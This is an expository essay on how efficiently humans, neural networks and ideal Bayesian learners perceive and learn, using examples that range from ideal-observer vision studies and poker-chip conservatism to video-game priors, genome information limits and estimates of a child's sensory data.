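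People also used the information in Tjan and colleagues' large silhouettes only about half as efficiently as in the small ones, which were a third as wide but carried about the same information. Human efficiency was lower still because the objects always appeared in exactly the same place, which the ideal observer exploited fully. When Tjan and colleagues moved the small silhouettes at random among 1,000 nearby positions, the ideal observer needed twice the energy, while people needed no more. Human efficiency therefore doubled, and the headroom fell from about 13 to about 6.

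Half of that headroom came from knowledge that is almost never available outside a laboratory. A visual system that ignores exact position loses little in everyday life, where objects can appear anywhere, but a machine built for a fixed camera on a production line could use position.

The practical value of using more of the available information depends on how scarce that information is. At 1% efficiency, we need ten times as much contrast as an ideal observer to read a word. This inefficiency makes no difference on a well-lit page, where the contrast is far above both thresholds, but it would make a large difference at dusk, in a noisy pub or with a grainy X-ray.

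### Is human perception optimal?

These numbers seem to conflict with the common description of human perception as optimal or nearly so, partly because the two rely on different standards. Statistical efficiency counts internal noise as a loss, but many researchers take that noise as given and ask whether people make the best decisions they can with the noisy signals in their brains.

Even by that more lenient standard, people make many systematic errors. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018) reviewed a large body of evidence for them in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*. People set their criteria for saying "yes" in the wrong place, trade speed against accuracy badly, misjudge how confident they should be, and sometimes weight cues wrongly. Rahnev and Denison recommend that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead build detailed models of what observers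 do.

The vision scientists Wilson Geisler and Johannes Burge make the best case for optimality. They argue that evolution shaped vision for natural scenes. Solid shapes in television static are a poor test of that idea. In *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance*, Burge and Geisler (2015) made quarter-second movies by moving photographs of natural scenes behind a small window. Viewers judged which of two movies moved faster, and no movie appeared twice. The ideal observer used the statistics of thousands of other natural movies, which the researchers had first passed through a model of the human eye.

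People's performance fell with speed in the same way as the ideal observer's, and a single number for each person accounted for the gap between the two. People's sensitivity was only 0.50 to 0.64 times the ideal, although the paper calls their performance "nearly optimal". Squaring those values gives efficiencies of 25% to 41%.

In *Predicting the partition of behavioral variability in speed perception with naturalistic stimuli*, Chin and Burge tried to explain this gap. They showed three people the same trials twice. Internal noise differs between the two showings, but a fixed flaw in how the brain processes a movie causes the same error both times. Chin and Burge used how often the viewers repeated their answers to estimate the correlation between the viewers' internal judgements of speed on the two showings.

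If σ²(movie) is the variance that differences between the movies cause, and σ²(noise) is the variance from internal noise, this correlation is

ρ = σ²(movie) / (σ²(movie) + σ²(noise))

If an observer processes the movies ideally and then adds noise, efficiency is almost exactly the same fraction, because the ideal observer's errors come almost entirely from the movies. A fixed flaw in processing would add errors that repeat, which would raise the correlation above the efficiency. The three viewers had efficiencies of 43%, 41% and 17%, and correlations of 0.45, 0.43 and 0.18. Chin and Burge conclude that internal noise causes at least 85% of the inefficiency.

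This is good evidence that the brain's method for judging speed is close to the best possible. *The lawful imprecision of human surface tilt estimation in natural scenes* reaches a similar conclusion about judging surface tilt, because a model based on the statistics of natural scenes predicted people's errors trial by trial. Neither result shows that people are close to the ideal at recognising objects or words, where they seem to fall short mostly because they do not use all the available information.

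Whether the human loss comes from noise or from a poor method makes little difference for machines, since a computer does not have to add the brain's noise. Machines therefore have room to improve on human performance in Chin and Burge's task by a factor of about 2 to 6. The factor may be larger, because a camera could record details that the modelled eye blurs out before they reach the ideal observer.

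Natural scenes may still leave less room to improve on human perception than simple laboratory tasks do. Geisler, Burge and colleagues (2014) point out that when the stimulus is fixed and simple, neural noise and flaws in processing usually limit performance. In most natural tasks, the stimuli also vary greatly, which makes the task harder even for the ideal observer. Chin and Burge saw the same effect when they replaced the natural movies with plain moving stripes. Viewers became more accurate but less consistent, because internal noise now accounted for most of their errors. However, even the natural movies were simplified, because the researchers averaged each frame vertically, which left only patterns of vertical stripes.

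### Neural networks on the same scale

A neural network can match the ideal observer on simple tasks. Reith and Wandell (2019) tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on detecting exactly specified signals in noise. It performed as well as the ideal observer on striped patterns and several kinds of real-world image, including faces.

In May 2026, Anne Peiris, Jaykishan Patel and Richard Murray of York University presented *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*. They had 18 networks, one from each family in the PyTorch software library, sort photographs into 1,000 object categories, with 50 photographs per category. In white noise, the networks' efficiency was about 7 in 100,000, a headroom of about 14,000. The networks therefore needed roughly 120 times as much contrast as an ideal observer.

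Peiris and colleagues also filtered the noise to find which level of detail mattered most. The networks depended on a limited range, with the finest useful detail about four times as fine as the coarsest. The ideal observers relied most on the coarsest information in the images. According to earlier work that the paper cites, people depend on a range two to four times narrower still, so a narrow range alone cannot explain why the networks did so badly.

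The networks' 0.007% and the 2.7% to 7.8% for people naming solid objects come from tasks too different to show that human vision is hundreds of times more efficient. Tjan and colleagues' viewers chose among four shapes and had studied all 32 images beforehand, while the networks chose among 1,000 categories of photograph. Peiris and colleagues report no human efficiency for their task. Human efficiency falls quickly as stimuli become more complex, so it could be well below 1% for photographs too.

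The figure also depends on what information the ideal observer is given. Nobody has the true statistics of all possible dog photographs, so an ideal observer might instead store the test photographs. It would then only have to identify which stored photograph is under the noise, whereas a network has to recognise a dog it has never seen. Much of the gap between them would come from the ideal observer's extra information.

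Networks trained only on clean photographs cope unusually badly with white noise, and training them on noisy images helps. Reith and Wandell's result suggests that nothing built into this kind of network keeps it far from ideal performance, at least when the signal is simple and known. For a fair comparison, people and networks would need to classify the same noisy photographs after similar experience with noise. *Evaluating ideal observers for large target identification tasks under additive white noise* (Oluk and Geisler, 2025) provides software for calculating ideal performance when there are many possible targets, which should make such an experiment easier.

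## How fast people learn compared with an ideal learner

A person can be bad at reading faint words but quick to learn from finding out the answers, or the reverse. People usually improve less from one trial to the next than an ideal learner does, sometimes far less, but in a few tasks they improve almost as much.

### Learning within four trials

Trenti and colleagues borrowed the method behind their moving-dot task from *Perceptual learning through optimization of attentional weighting* (Eckstein, Abbey and colleagues, 2004). In the original version, a faint, elongated blob appeared in noise at one of eight locations, and the viewer had to say where. The blob took one of four forms, which differed in orientation and in whether they were lighter or darker than the background. The experimenters picked one form at random, used it throughout a block of four trials, and gave the viewer feedback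 after each answer.

On the first trial, the viewer has to look for four forms in eight places, which makes 32 possibilities. A viewer who has worked out the form has only eight possibilities left and can ignore noise that looks like one of the other forms.

People improved over the four trials, which took less than a minute, with the largest gain between the first and second. The ideal learner also gained most between those two trials, so the early jump comes from the task rather than anything special about human learning. But the ideal learner improved more overall, so people's statistical efficiency fell by 23% from the first trial to the fourth.

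Abbey, Pham and colleagues (2008), in *Contrast and stimulus information effects in rapid learning of a visual task*, introduced learning efficiency and calculated it from threshold energies:

learning efficiency = 100% × (threshold energy that earlier trials save the person) / (threshold energy that they save the ideal learner)

If earlier trials reduce the signal energy the ideal learner needs by six units, and the energy a person needs by 1.5 units, the person's learning efficiency is 25%. In the blob task, people's learning efficiency rose with the contrast of the blob and from trial to trial within a block. People improved more when the possible blobs differed in both orientation and polarity (light or dark) than when they differed only in orientation, because there was more to learn, but their learning efficiency was no higher.

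The moving dots gave the worst results. Three people, one of them an author of the study, each completed 1,000 blocks. Their accuracy was 15% to 31% higher on the fourth trial than on the first, depending on the person and on whether each patch had 10 or 20 dots. (A rise from 65% to 80% correct would count as 23%.) This gain was larger than with blobs or faces.

For comparison, Trenti and colleagues gave the ideal learner a smaller difference in speed, so that it did no better than each person on the first trial. Its accuracy then rose by about 30% to 60%. Nearly all of this gain came on the second trial, so one trial of experience helped the ideal learner more than three trials helped the people. People's statistical efficiency started below 7% and fell by 76% to 87% over the block. Their average learning efficiency never reached 18%. Both measures were lower with 20 dots than with 10, because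 people made little use of the extra information.

Faces seem to be an exception. Matthew Peterson, Craig Abbey and Miguel Eckstein (2009) used artificial faces that differed mainly in one feature, such as the nose or the mouth, and kept that feature the same for four trials. Accuracy rose by only 10% to 15%, but Trenti and colleagues describe the learning as comparable to the ideal learner's.

Peterson and colleagues suspected that this result overstated how well their viewers learned. The viewers knew that all four features were equally likely to matter, but they may have relied on their favourites at first. Someone who starts badly has more room to improve, so a poor first trial can make the later learning look ideal, or even better than ideal.

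How quickly people learn also depends on what they have to learn. Jordan Suchow and Denis Pelli (2013) studied people practising identifying faint letters, which requires detecting each letter's features and then combining them. A computer performed one of these steps optimally so that the experimenters could measure how well people did the other. People learned to combine features about four times as fast as they learned to detect them. After 1,000 trials, they were also about seven times as efficient at combining features as at detecting them.

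Learning the statistics of a long sequence can take days. In *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models*, 25 people responded on eight days to sequences of stimuli with the same underlying statistics. On the first day, an ideal observer that knew those statistics could not predict how quickly people would respond to each stimulus. Its predictions then improved steadily as people learned the statistics.

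### Why people learn too little from a trial

People in the blob experiments seem to have learned nothing from their mistakes. Eckstein and colleagues found no improvement on trials that followed a wrong answer, even though the viewer had received feedback. The ideal learner uses the feedback whether its answer was right or wrong. A model that learned only after correct answers also largely explained the results of Abbey and colleagues. If a task is hard enough that viewers get only 65% of first trials right, they would start 35% of second trials having learned nothing.

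In the motion task, the feedback also came too late to help much. The dots moved for only a fifth of a second and disappeared before the screen showed which patch mattered. To learn the target's direction, the viewer had to remember how the dots in that patch had moved.

Trenti and colleagues tested several explanations by handicapping the ideal learner. In one version, the learner partly forgot which patch the feedback had pointed to, and gave the correct patch only twice the weight of each other patch. Overall, it improved about as much as the viewers did, but it did not show their quick gain followed by slower ones. The viewers also reported no trouble remembering the location.

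Another version of the learner remembered the patch but had a noisy memory of the dots' directions. It matched one person well, and it matched the other two best when it also ignored feedback after wrong answers. The memory noise had to have a standard deviation of 83° to 93°, about twice the spread the experimenters built into the dots' directions. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from three people and the noise level was chosen to fit each of them. But if memory is the main problem, machines could avoid most of the loss, since a computer can store the whole display until the feedback arrives.

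### Bags of poker chips

In these visual tasks, it is hard to tell poor learning from poor sight or memory. Psychologists in the 1960s avoided this problem by giving people evidence that anyone could see and count.

One bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 30% red and 70% blue. An experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. What is the probability that the bag is the mostly red one?

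Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same number. Four of the red chips cancel out the four blue ones, which leaves a net evidence of four red chips:

odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1, so the probability is 0.97

People typically say about 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. A single red chip would justify those odds, so people treat four net chips as if they were one. Even an answer of 0.8 would reflect only 1.6 chips of evidence.

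People in the experiments changed their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to the change that Bayes' theorem requires, but by too little. The psychologist Ward Edwards called this tendency conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, first published in 1968, he wrote that people needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as they should have after one.

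Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, varied the task in three experiments. Neither the prior probabilities nor the amount of data affected conservatism. People were closer to Bayes' theorem when each chip was weaker evidence, as with bags that are 60% and 40% red. They also learned more when the experimenters paid them for good estimates, and did best when they gave answers as odds on a logarithmic scale.

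More recent work measures conservatism by fitting a formula to people's answers:

log(odds after) = α × log(strength of the new evidence) + β × log(odds before)

This is the log-odds formula from the coin example with two weights added, α for new evidence and β for prior beliefs. Bayes' theorem sets both to 1. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) combined estimates from eight papers in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* and found an average α of 0.47 and an average β of 0.90. Their own analysis of answers from four papers gave 0.33 and 0.95. People therefore give their prior beliefs almost full weight, but give new evidence less than half the weight that Bayes' theorem gives it.

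If α is the same for every chip, a person needs 1/α times as many chips as an ideal Bayesian learner to become equally confident. The two estimates of α give factors of 2.1 and 3.0, both within Edwards's range of two to five.

However, this headroom applies only to confidence. If the two bags are equally likely at the start, the best guess is always the bag that matches the majority of the chips drawn. A conservative person makes the same guess as an ideal learner and is right just as often.

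Underweighting evidence leads to worse choices when the evidence conflicts with a strong prior. Suppose the mostly blue bag was nine times as likely as the mostly red one at the start. Drawing eight red chips and four blue ones should then make the mostly red bag 3.3 times as likely as the mostly blue one. A person with an α of 0.47 would raise the odds of the mostly red bag by a factor of only 4.9 and still choose the mostly blue bag. This person would need to see six more red chips than blue ones to change their mind, when three more should have been enough. Conservatism can also delay a decision if someone keeps collecting evidence until they feel sure.

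### Judging evidence and combining it

Edwards believed that people usually understand what each chip means but are bad at combining the evidence from several chips. If so, they should do better when a computer does the combining. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) tested such a system for the US Air Force. Thirty-four people read fictional intelligence reports and considered whether the reports pointed to peace or to one of several possible wars. Some judged only how strongly each item favoured one hypothesis over another, and a computer multiplied their judgements. Others updated the overall odds themselves.

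The computer-assisted system drew at least twice as much certainty from the reports as any other system. Nobody could calculate the right answers for these invented crises, so the extra certainty might have been overconfidence. In a smaller experiment where the correct odds were known, the computer-assisted answers were roughly right, though sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough.

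In a follow-up, people who could see the computer's running total while they judged new items extracted only about 65% as much certainty as people who could not. Edwards suspected that those who saw the total were adjusting their judgements to get the total they wanted. He also describes a 1965 study in which nurses judged the condition of patients after surgery. The nurses' judgements of individual symptoms, multiplied together, implied much more confidence than the overall probabilities they gave.

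These results support Edwards's explanation, but people may also dislike giving extreme answers. This would affect the overall odds more than the judgement of any single item, because the overall odds are usually larger. The improvement that Phillips and Edwards found with a logarithmic scale suggests that some conservatism comes from how people report their beliefs. But both groups in the Air Force experiment used logarithmic scales, and the difference between them was still large.

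### When caution makes sense

Outside the laboratory, evidence is often less reliable than it looks. *The importance of being conservative* (1978) argues that conservatism may be a sensible way to compensate for this. Bayes' theorem gives the right answer only if the learner describes the evidence correctly. If the learner overlooks the chance that some reports are false, or treats reports from one source as independent, the odds are likely to be too extreme.

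For example, suppose the 12 chips were three independent draws, two red and one blue, each reported four times. The net evidence would then be a single red chip, and 0.7 would be exactly right. Newspaper stories, witnesses who have talked to each other, and symptoms with a common cause often overlap like this. People rarely know how much they overlap, so a general habit of discounting evidence could serve them well.

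This is a less convincing defence of the answers people give in the experiment itself, where they can see the chips. Distrust of the reported colours would justify an answer of 0.7 only if a person thought that 37% of them were wrong. More plausibly, people bring a useful habit into a situation where it doesn't apply. Winkler and Murphy, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, ask how far laboratory findings such as conservatism carry over to more realistic situations. If the habit is well suited to ordinary evidence, the room for improvement in everyday life is smaller than a factor of two to five. A machine could still gain by working out which reports are independent and which sources are reliable, instead of discounting all of them.

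Zhu and colleagues propose that people update too little because changing a belief takes mental effort. In their model, a person tries to get close to the answer that Bayes' theorem gives, but pays a cost for moving away from the old belief. The person chooses the new belief q that minimises

D(q, Bayesian belief) + λ × D(q, old belief)

where D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ is the cost of changing a belief. The solution gives the old belief its full weight and gives the new evidence a weight of 1/(1 + λ). This is the pattern in the experiments, and a weight of 0.47 corresponds to a λ of about 1.1.

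The model also predicts that people will give less weight to each piece of evidence when the evidence is more informative, which fits what Phillips and Edwards found with stronger and weaker chips. Children's answers agree with Bayes' theorem more often as they get older. Zhu and colleagues can reproduce this trend by assuming that the cost falls with age, but this is weak support because they did not measure the cost.

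The model's main weakness is that it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. If larger changes of belief take more effort, people will change their beliefs too little. But it is not obvious why the effort should depend on the size of the change, since multiplying the odds by 30 is no harder than multiplying them by 2. The model also cannot explain why people sometimes overreact, particularly to weak evidence, because its weight for evidence never exceeds 1. If effort is the cause of underreaction, however, a machine could easily do better, because multiplying odds takes a computer very little work.

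### Tasks in which people come close to the ideal

People can do much better when they learn without calculating probabilities. In *Bayesian learning of visual chunks by human observers* (2008), Gergő Orbán and colleagues studied how people learn which shapes belong together from many scenes of several shapes each. A simple associative learner would record how often each pair of shapes appears together. The study's ideal learner instead uses Bayes' theorem to look for the smallest set of chunks, or groups of shapes, that can account for the scenes.

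The two could differ if every scene contained either none of the shapes A, B and C or exactly two of them, with all four combinations equally common. Any two of the shapes would then appear together as often as expected by chance, so a learner could learn nothing from counting pairs. But whether A and B were present would determine whether C was. In an experiment in which the pairs carried no useful information, people still performed well above chance, as the ideal learner predicted. The ideal learner also reproduced the results of many earlier experiments.

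This is good evidence that people look for the right kind of structure. It is weaker evidence about sample efficiency, because a person could follow the same pattern as the ideal learner and still need several times as many scenes.

The best-known case for near-optimal human inference is *Optimal predictions in everyday cognition* by Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006). They asked people to predict a total from a single number, such as the lifespan of a man who is now 18 or the total box office of a film that has taken $10 million so far.

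The prior here is how common each possible total is. If we come across something at a random point in its course, and the total is T, every value t up to T is equally likely. The probability of the number we see is therefore proportional to 1/T, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(T given t) ∝ P(T) / T, for T of at least t

A good guess is the median of this distribution, the value that the true total is equally likely to fall above or below. Human lifespans cluster around an average, so the guess for an 18-year-old should be close to that average. Film takings have no typical size, and a few films earn far more than the rest. If the prior for takings is proportional to 1/T^γ, the median is t × 2^(1/γ), so the best guess is the takings so far multiplied by a constant, which is 2 if γ is 1.

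Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared these ideal guesses, based on real statistics, with the median guess of a large group of people. The two were close for lifespans, film takings, the lengths of poems and several other quantities. People seemed to know which rule suited each quantity. They did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, whose length they overestimated.

Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei (2008) objected that the median of a group can be accurate even if its members know very little. They simulated people who each remembered only two examples of a quantity and used a simple rule to guess from them. The simulated median was about as good as the median of real people's guesses. The spread of the real guesses was also closer to the spread in the simulation than to the spread expected from people with accurate priors.

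Stephan Lewandowsky, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish (2009) replied with an experiment on individuals that used each answer to generate the same person's next question. If a person uses Bayes' theorem, their answers should drift over many rounds towards their own prior, whatever the first question was. The answers settled into distributions that resembled the real ones and did not fit the two-example rule. Individuals therefore seem to know much more than they could learn from two examples, although the method infers their priors by assuming that their reasoning is roughly Bayesian.

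People in these tasks get a sample of one number, and they infer about as much from it as possible because they already know a lot about lifespans and films. The experiments do not measure how many examples people needed to acquire that knowledge.

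## What evolution and childhood contribute to human learning

Knowing in advance that only one in 1,000 hypotheses is plausible saves a learner about 10 bits of evidence (log₂ 1,000). The number of samples this saves depends on how informative each sample is. Gathering ten bits takes at least 19 questions in the game of twenty questions with unreliable answers, and about 340 flips when telling the fair coin from the 60% coin.

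A learner with a wrong prior needs more data. Suppose a learner assigns 99% probability to one thousandth of the hypotheses. If the truth is among them, the learner needs almost ten fewer bits of information than one that starts with all hypotheses equally likely, but if the truth is elsewhere, it needs nearly seven more.

### A video game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps people. Forty people played a simple game in which a robot climbs platforms and ladders to reach a princess. They finished without instructions in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another 40 people played the same game with unfamiliar textures in place of recognisable objects, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A reinforcement-learning program that started with no knowledge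 of the world took about 4 million actions in either version. It therefore needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did in the original game, and about 600 times as many with the unfamiliar textures.

The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. Each version had 120 players, who knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish quickly. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version.

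| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
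| Textured empty space, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these object cues hidden at once | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing what a key is for mattered less than two more general assumptions: that anything that stands out is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys had a smaller effect, raising the time to about three minutes.

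When the experimenters hid all the object cues, players moved almost at random. Many gave up, even after the pay rose from $1 to $2.25, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, because so many people gave up and there was a 30-minute limit.

The altered games might simply have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues gave their program similar versions of the small game. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what they could support made no significant difference to the program's performance. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has an assumption of visual similarity built in.

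Losing the object cues made people about 11 times slower. Their prior knowledge probably speeds them up by more than that, because they still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

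Some of this knowledge seems to develop very early. Two-month-old infants expect objects to move as connected wholes, and they start grouping things by similarity at three to five months. At about 18 months or later, they learn to recognise particular objects quickly and to tell a safe step from a cliff. Players therefore did worst when the cues that infants use first were hidden. This suggests that evolution or the first few months of life provide the most useful priors, although a ranking of only four or five cues is weak evidence.

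Another approach is to give people and programs initial training before comparing them. Prinster (2019), in *On sample efficiency in artificial and biological agents*, designed a set of tasks for both to learn after this training, to control for what people already know. The training can make both familiar with a task, but it cannot give a program the experience people gain in childhood.

### Programs with human-like priors

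In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave a program called EMPA some concepts that infants seem to have, including objects, physical contact, agents and goals. Each of its hypotheses is a complete set of rules for a game, covering how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how a player wins or loses. With only ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules. If all were equally likely, identifying one would take about 125 bits.

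EMPA uses Bayes' theorem to infer which rules are most probable, then simulates the game under those rules to plan its moves. To learn quickly, it brings together kinds of objects that it has not yet observed touching.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, using a score that rewards completing many levels in few steps. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human performance on 79 games, and better than people on about two-thirds of them. A standard deep-learning program, Double DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, people and EMPA could win every level within 500 steps, while Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million. (Later deep-learning programs need much less practice.)

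The right concepts, combined with Bayesian inference and planning, are therefore enough for learning at roughly human speed. How much the concepts contribute is less clear, because EMPA also learns and explores differently from Double DQN. When Tsividis and colleagues made it explore at random, it failed badly at many games. EMPA also had two advantages over people. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and its hypotheses were written in the same language as the games, so the true rules were always among them.

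It's better to keep the learning rule fixed when isolating the effect of a prior. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this with artificial languages, such as the set of strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They generated thousands of languages from a Bayesian model that favours simple rules. For each language, they trained a temporary copy of a neural network on a few strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better.

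McCoy and Griffiths tested the result on 56 new languages. A standard network needed about ten times as many strings as a Bayesian learner to reach the same level. The network with the adjusted starting weights came close to the Bayesian learner, although it had the same architecture as the standard network and learned each language by the same method.

The benefit was much smaller on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children. The prior lowered perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, only from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped more when data were scarce, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 for a small network trained on 1/32 of the text.

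Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"*, argue that the network acquired only a good starting point, which further training can undo, and not a prior. When they trained it for longer, it increasingly memorised its examples and did worse on new strings. They also object that the original test considered only the 25 most common strings of each language. In one language, every string is a run of As followed by an equal number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 As, whereas the Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works for any length.

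The tenfold saving therefore holds for common strings and brief training, but the network did not learn the underlying rules as well as the Bayesian learner. A good starting point can make an ordinary learning method look far more efficient without improving the method.

### What fits in the genome

Evolution has drawn on the lives of an enormous number of animals, but it can pass on only what fits in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

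Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares this with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring diagram. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the full diagram would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *The data black hole at the center of AI* applies the same argument to language models. At one byte each, five trillion parameters would fill more than 6,000 genomes, so evolution cannot have given people the equivalent of a trained model's parameters by encoding each one separately.

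Zador concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring the brain. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Inherited rules can also produce elaborate behaviour. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. Zador argues that animals learn so quickly because of this innate structure. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* gives the same explanation for how a toddler can learn to speak from so much less data than a language model.

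Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with a small network that acts as a genome by generating the connections of a larger one. The "genome" had 322 times fewer parameters than the larger network, which recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training. An ordinary network reached 98% after full training, and guessing would give 10%. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a network generated from a genome with 92 times fewer parameters reached 76% before training, compared with 89% for an ordinary network after full training.

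A small genome can therefore encode much more skill than its size suggests. But the networks in the photograph experiment started further along the same learning curve and did not learn any faster afterwards. The digit network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, although some of what the photograph network inherited helped with house numbers. These experiments support Zador's claim about innate ability better than his claim about fast learning.

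The bound on Solomonoff's method implies that an ideal learner without the genome's 6 billion bits of information would incur at most 6 billion bits of extra prediction loss in total. Over a training corpus of 50 trillion tokens, this is about 0.0001 bits per token, which is negligible. Over the 200 million tokens of language a person takes in by adulthood, it is 30 bits per token, several times as much information as the words carry. The genome is thus large enough to make a huge difference to a learner with as little data as a person, but its absence would hardly matter to an ideal learner with as much text as a language model. A lack of inherited knowledge can therefore explain language models' need for trillions of tokens only if they learn far from ideally.

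### Inherited learning signals

The genome could also influence what the brain tries to learn. Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that AI researchers have neglected this possibility. Most language models learn from one simple signal, the error in predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution has given the brain many specialised signals for different regions and stages of development.

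He illustrates this with a theory by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in which simple inherited circuits make a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch, using the person's knowledge of the world. It eventually responds to the words "there's a spider on your back", although evolution could not have anticipated them. Similar signals for faces, friendship or status could direct learning towards what matters, and each might take very little space in the genome.

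This would explain how a small genome can save a lot of data, but Marblestone calls it a hunch and doesn't estimate the saving. It is also unclear whether such signals count as a prior or as part of the learning rule, because they contain knowledge about what matters and also change how the brain learns from each experience.

### How much data a child receives

Childhood provides the rest of a person's priors. A child hears far fewer words than a language model is trained on, but also sees, hears and touches things all day. Most of a child's raw data probably comes through the eyes.

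The signals leave each eye along about a million nerve fibres. From recordings of guinea-pig retinas, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human fibre carries about 10 bits per second. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so the second might add only 20% more information. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, which gives

10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes

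A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains about 20 terabytes of information, if each token carries four bits. On these figures, the child has received 15 times as much data as a language model trained on that corpus.

Other measurements of single cells are similar. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits per second, and *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites averages of 13 and 21 bits per second for two groups of guinea-pig cells. But *The restless brain* puts the total leaving the retina at only a million bits per second, of which 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun assumed a much higher rate of 80 bits per second for each of two million fibres.

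| Assumed flow of visual information | Total by age 12 | Compared with 20 terabytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits per second in each of 2 million fibres | 4,000 terabytes | 200 times as much |
| 10 bits per second per fibre, with 20% added for the second eye | 300 terabytes | 15 times as much |
| A million bits per second in total | 25 terabytes | about the same |
| 10,000 bits per second reaching the visual cortex | 0.25 terabytes | an eightieth |

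We would not know how much a child can learn from this stream even if we had an exact figure for its size. What we see changes little from one second to the next, and most of the detail is as uninformative as the skin of the falling apple. Text is more selective, because people write down what they think is worth knowing.

### Learning without sight or hearing

*The data black hole at the center of AI* objects that blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. If people learned quickly because of a huge stream of sensory data, those who miss most of it should learn much more slowly. The essay adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, so extra language cannot be making up for the missing sensory data.

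Estimates differ on how much sensory data blindness removes. Some put vision at more than 99% of the total, so blindness would reduce the data at least a hundredfold. Others suggest that the remaining senses together provide about as much as vision does, so blindness would only halve it. Deafblind people are a stronger case because they lack both of the main channels, but many could see or hear when they were very young. Helen Keller, the best-known example, lost both senses at 19 months, when infants already have several of the priors in the game experiment.

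The senses also provide overlapping information. A child can learn by touch that objects are solid, keep their shape and fall when dropped, and may learn this as well from a few thousand encounters as from years of video. Blind people also learn from what sighted people tell them. Someone who loses 99% of the bits might therefore lose much less than 99% of the useful information.

These replies explain how blind people can learn so much, but they also support the main point. If touch and conversation are enough, most of the 300 terabytes are unnecessary for general intelligence, and a comparison that counts all of that data for sighted people makes human learning look less efficient than it is. The argument does not show whether people need so little data because of what they inherit or because of how they learn, since blind and sighted people share both advantages.

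### Prior knowledge or a better way of learning?

The best measurements suggest that prior knowledge makes learning at least ten times as efficient. People took about 11 times as long to finish the platform game when they couldn't use some of their priors, and a standard network needed about ten times as many strings as one with better starting weights. The programs in the EMPA experiments often differed by a factor of 100 or more, but that difference also reflects better exploration and planning.

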